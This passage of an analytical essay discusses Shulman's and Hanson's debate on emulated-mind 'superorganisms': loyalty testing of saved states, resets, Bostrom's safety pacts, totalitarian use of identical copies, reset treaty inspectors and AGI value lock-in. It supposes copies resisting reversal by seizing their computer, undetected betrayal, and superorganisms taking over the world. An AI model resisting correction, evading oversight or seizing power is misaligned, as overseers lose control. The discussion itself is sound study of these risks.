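A superorganism could also profit from its inventions without help from the courts. If a lineage finds a way to do a dollar's worth of work with 80 cents' worth of hardware, and the improved copies multiply freely, competition among them pushes the price down to 80 cents and nobody recovers the cost of the research. Software companies rely on copyright to prevent this, but labour would be a much larger business cost than software is today, so businesses would be much more tempted to steal an improved worker. Members of a superorganism could agree to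 limit their numbers, keep the price just under a dollar and spend the difference on more research.

A ban in one country would face the same difficulty as Bostrom's tax on outsourcing. With economies doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon have most of the world's wealth and weapons, and could disarm other countries by force.

Shulman gives the example of two powers that could each completely destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, he argues, the loss would be no worse than the everyday deletion of its members, because it could replace them as it built new computers. If its economy doubled every month, this would take a little over three months.

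The example probably exaggerates how willing a superorganism would be to attack. It would lose most of its computers as well as its members. Hanson predicted that selection would make ems careful with their lineage's whole fortune, even if they were casual about their own lives. A threat to destroy every copy of the saved state would also deter it, but threats to kill individuals, which deter most humans, would have little effect.

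### Testing one mind and starting it many times

A group whose members accept deletion can also guard its values in a way that ordinary people can't. Testers first examine one saved state thoroughly by starting many copies from it, giving them psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and observing the brain model directly. One copy might be offered a bribe, another threatened and a third ordered to do something cruel. No copy remembers the tests given to earlier copies, so the testers can repeat a situation with slight changes and it will still be new to each copy.

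If the testers are satisfied, they start the working copies from the exact state they tested. Shulman suggests that members could agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, before experience has changed their values much. Fresh copies then replace them, so every worker starts with the loyalties that the testers examined, however long the superorganism lasts.

Even extensive tests leave some risk. If N copies each run for a subjective day and none betrays the group, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of betrayal is below about 3/N per copy per day, provided the tests resemble the real work. A thousand computers at k = 1,000 could complete a million test days in one calendar day, lowering the limit to three in a million. A superorganism with a billion members could still have up to 3,000 traitors each subjective day.

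Identical minds are also likely to fail together. If the testers missed a situation in which she would mutiny, most copies who faced it might mutiny at once, whereas some soldiers in an ordinary army would probably hesitate.

### What a reset loses

At k = 1,000, a copy who lasts one subjective day runs for 86 seconds of calendar time. A subjective day is long enough to answer a customer's question, but some research needs a year of learning. The emulated researchers might pass notes to fresh copies, but this would work only if reading them didn't take up too much of each copy's life.

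Suppose it takes 1 per cent as long to read about earlier work as it took to do it. Let T be the length of each copy's life and K(n) the work accumulated after n copies, both measured in subjective days. The next copy spends 0.01K(n) reading and the rest of her life adding to the work, so

K(n+1) = K(n) + T − 0.01K(n).

Progress stops at K = 100T, when the reading takes up her whole life. The table shows how long a series of copies would need to accumulate 365 days of work.

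| Subjective life of each copy | Calendar time at k = 1,000 | Copies needed | Total subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86 seconds | Never gets there; work stalls at 100 days | No limit |
| 4 days | 5.8 minutes | 243 | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 10 minutes | 74 | 1.4 years |
| 30 days | 43 minutes | 13 | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 8.8 hours | 1 | 1 year |

On these assumptions, monthly resets hinder the project only a little, but daily resets make it impossible. Resets would probably hinder it more in practice, because a researcher who has spent a year on a problem can't fully write down her sense of which ideas are promising.

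Notes can also change the group's culture and how the copies behave, even though each copy starts with the same values. After a century, the notes might contain warnings about whom to distrust, stories about enemies, and excuses for orders that once seemed shocking. Each new copy would probably believe them, because earlier copies of her wrote them. The superorganism could allow only technical notes, but technical facts sometimes change people's minds too.

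The alternative is to let one copy learn for a year and then save her changed mind. The testers could examine the new state as carefully as the first, but if they compare each year's state only with the one before, small changes can add up. Tests that miss a yearly change of a tenth of a standard deviation could miss a total change of ten standard deviations in a century if every change went the same way, or typically about one if the directions were random. The testers would do better to compare every new state with the original, though they would still have to decide which differences came from harmless learning.

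### A pact with an earlier self

Bostrom worries that an upload's basic preferences might drift as she installs or learns new abilities. His "safety pacts" would give a trusted copy, made beforehand, a limited time to reverse any changes it judged to be for the worse.

A reset removes every change, including improvements, while a pact lets the earlier copy keep the changes she approves of. For example, an emulation might study ethics for a hundred subjective years, then give away most of her money and stop calling her sister. The earlier copy might admire the first change and be appalled by the second, and she might be wrong about either. To understand the later self's reasons, she may have to study much of what the later self studied, which could change her too. If she doesn't, she may reject conclusions she would have accepted with more time. Bostrom suggests exploring how such pacts relate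 to philosophical theories that explain value by what an ideal observer would approve of, but he doesn't say how much the earlier copy should learn before deciding.

If the overseer runs at human speed and takes a day to decide, a later self at k = 1,000 will have lived another 2.7 years by then. The overseer must either run equally fast or pause the later self during each review. She must also control the computer, because the later self may regard reversal as death and try to prevent it. The pact would be easier to enforce in a superorganism, whose members already accept deletion.

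### Preserving a tyrant's aims

Resetting preserves bad values as reliably as good ones. Shulman imagines a ruling group that uses billions of copies of a few saved states to staff its army, police force and bureaucracy, perhaps with one copy for every other resident. The group could use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but it could also create what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

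High speed would make such surveillance much easier. At k = 1,000, an emulation has 24,000 subjective hours in a calendar day, enough to watch everything a thousand people did that day. Eight million emulations could therefore watch all eight billion people now alive.

Human dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may lose faith in them. An emulated dictator's guards could all be copies of one fanatical supporter, saved when she was most devoted to him. Her values would be within the known human range, and the guards might match her perfectly, but the people they controlled would have no security.

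Choosing a kind donor would not be enough either, because training and alterations come before the final state is saved. Shulman warns that if a change raises productivity but also increases the risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force everyone to adopt it, without anybody intending this. If operators make a million differently altered copies and keep the most productive one, that copy's output will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If output and concern for outsiders correlate at only −0.1 among the copies, its concern for outsiders will on average be about half a standard deviation below the mean. Ten similar rounds could lower that concern by about five standard deviations.

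These are standard deviations among the altered copies, so the change would be small if the alterations barely affected concern for others. Operators could also test for kindness and reject productive copies who lacked it. But a group that did so would sometimes give up its best workers, and its rivals might keep theirs.

### One ruling power or endless competition

Shulman concludes that superorganisms could more easily take over the world on behalf of objectionable values, because their copies agree so readily. But they could also reduce the danger of unrestrained competition in Bostrom's scenarios by forming a singleton that ended it.

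They might even do this by treaty. Two countries that distrust each other could each be governed by a different superorganism. To enforce a ban on dangerous technology, they would set up joint teams with copies from both sides. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. Every member could see the same evidence and raise the alarm independently. Messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. The members would regularly return to their saved states, so each country could let them inspect its most secret sites without fearing that they would pass on what they learned. More groups could join until the arrangement covered the whole world.

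Such inspectors would be good at keeping secrets but bad at noticing gradual changes. An inspector who starts afresh each day can't remember that a factory has been ordering slightly more material every week unless the treaty lets her keep records, which could also leak secrets. Both sides would also have to trust the program and the hardware it ran on. Even so, the proposal improves on human inspectors, who can't forget military secrets on request.

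Shulman thinks emulations would have good reasons to agree on a treaty before they spread into space. In a race between colonisers, the winners might be those that devote almost all their resources to travelling faster and leave little for worthwhile lives. A treaty would be very hard to arrange once the race had begun. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so emulations at k = 1,000 would wait over eight thousand subjective years for a reply from there.

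Shulman advises shaping the first emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation", because later superorganisms could inherit their values. This would be difficult in Hanson's economy, where investors look for productive people who will repay their loans. In the selection model used for Bostrom's scenarios, a slightly more productive type could take over in a single night, so anyone who wanted benevolent founders would have to choose them before that process began.

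### Hanson's reply

Hanson disputes most of this argument in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that coordination brings large gains but thinks Shulman underestimates the drawbacks of sharing values. He says small units share values much more closely than large ones, both in nature and in human organisations. For example, the parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a team agrees more than a nation. He therefore thinks emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but sees no reason to expect one that covers the world.

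The organisations in Hanson's comparison couldn't copy or reset their members. In the abstract of his Oxford talk, Shulman compares superorganisms to social insects and multicellular life, and multicellular life is a problem for Hanson's argument. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells with many different jobs, and nearly all carry the same genes because they descend from one fertilised egg. The cells that produce eggs and sperm develop separately from the others, much as a superorganism would keep its saved state apart from its workers. This arrangement can fail, as cancer shows, but it works well enough for cooperation on an enormous scale. Hanson could fairly answer that no animal has grown to cover the world either.

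Hanson also suspects Shulman of treating values as a small computer file that every part of a large mind can easily consult. He thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and parts that adapt to different conditions may develop different values. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work. This is a serious problem for any group whose members keep learning, but not for short-lived copies, because a reset restores the whole mind without anyone having to locate its values.

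Hanson identifies a different weakness of short-lived copies. A superorganism that relies on one central mind may innovate less, because there may be no easy way to combine what separate copies have learned at different jobs. A copy who is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. The group could hire the best emulation for every job, but then its members would have different values. Or it could train copies of one woman as lawyers, engineers and nurses. At k = 1,000, five years of training takes less than two calendar days, and testers could examine each specialist before saving her. These specialists would disagree more than identical copies would, but probably much less than people in an ordinary company.

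Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) gives a reason to expect larger groups. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Dai argues that copies of an AGI could profitably take over much larger parts of the economy than companies now own, because they would spend less effort on coordination. The argument applies less well to emulations, because an AGI might learn a specialism without changing its aims, while five years of work as a prison guard may change a person somewhat.

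More loyalty isn't always more profitable, however. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that strong family clans served farmers well, but industrial societies had to suppress them. Industry needed people who would move to new cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, while clans encouraged people to stay put and favour relatives. He expects em firms to watch for similar favouritism and avoid depending on any one clan. This is good evidence against a single clan taking over every kind of work. A clan of excellent lawyers, for example, might hire its own members as accountants even when better ones were available elsewhere.

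Hanson also argues that evolution and culture have already adapted people to loyal teams, so making them still more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. But humans evolved in groups that could not replace a dead member with an identical one, so their evolution does not show how loyal people could become if the group lost only an afternoon's memories when a member died.

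Hanson's best point is that people don't need to share values to get most of the economic benefits. His post suggests that an em could agree, before its creation, to start life with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. Property rights and contracts would enforce the agreement. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more. Hanson's scenario also relies on spurs, which are copies that end after a short task. If an ordinary contract can produce such workers, total devotion to a group offers less of a competitive advantage.

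Contracts work less well for soldiers and police than for office workers, because people who control the weapons can break agreements that others would be forced to keep. Reset copies would therefore be most valuable in the jobs where disloyalty is most dangerous, even if most of the economy ran on contracts.

Hanson later added that where one intensely trained em is best at a range of tasks, all the workers doing those tasks will be her copies, who will find it somewhat easier to agree on values. So he and Shulman both expect groups of like-minded copies, but disagree about how large and devoted these groups would become. Market competition alone doesn't seem enough to produce a superorganism that rules the world. That would probably also take a war, a treaty or early control of the technology.

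### Keeping values for millions of years

Shulman later returned to the question of how long a ruling power could keep its values. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed descriptions of many kinds of values perfectly, and that institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be technically possible, and allow that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intervention could end it.

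Storing the information is the easy part. A saved state of one petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. If each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of changing accidentally each day, a rough figure for ordinary computer memory, about 120,000 bits will be wrong after one day. But operators can keep three copies, compare them daily and correct any bit that differs from the other two. An error then goes uncorrected only if the same bit changes in two copies on the same day, which would happen about once in 500 years. With five copies, the same bit would have to change in three of them, which would take about ten trillion years on average.

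That calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that somebody keeps replacing worn-out hardware. A fire or malicious program could damage all five copies at once, so the operators would need to keep them far apart and on different systems.

Interpreting old values is harder than storing them, because a constitution may still be legible after a thousand years but not cover the questions people have by then. Finnveden and colleagues consider keeping the original minds as well, so that an institution could consult them when it was unsure what they would have wanted. This also addresses Hanson's doubt about separating values from the rest of a mind, because nobody would have to extract the founders' values or write them all down.

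The founders would still need someone to explain the modern world, and that person could influence their answers. Officials could reduce this risk by starting the same founder many times and having different people brief her. If her answer depended on who briefed her, they would know not to rely on it. They would have more reason to follow an answer she gave every time, though she might consistently misunderstand something that no one from her time could grasp.

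A more basic objection is that fixed values leave no room for moral growth. If a king had preserved his values this way a thousand years ago, slavery might still be legal, and he would have considered the system a success. Bostrom called a changeless society a "fossilized world" and thought it undesirable in itself.

An institution could try to preserve a way of making decisions instead of a fixed set of conclusions. It might require open debate, protect minorities and let the founders approve changes after hearing the arguments. But arguments aren't the only thing that changes people's values. Someone may give up a prejudice after working for ten years beside people she disliked, and a founder who wakes for an afternoon can't have that experience. The institution could let one copy live through those ten years and then ask an earlier copy whether to accept her new view, as in Bostrom's safety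 pact. If the earlier copy still had the prejudice, she might well refuse.
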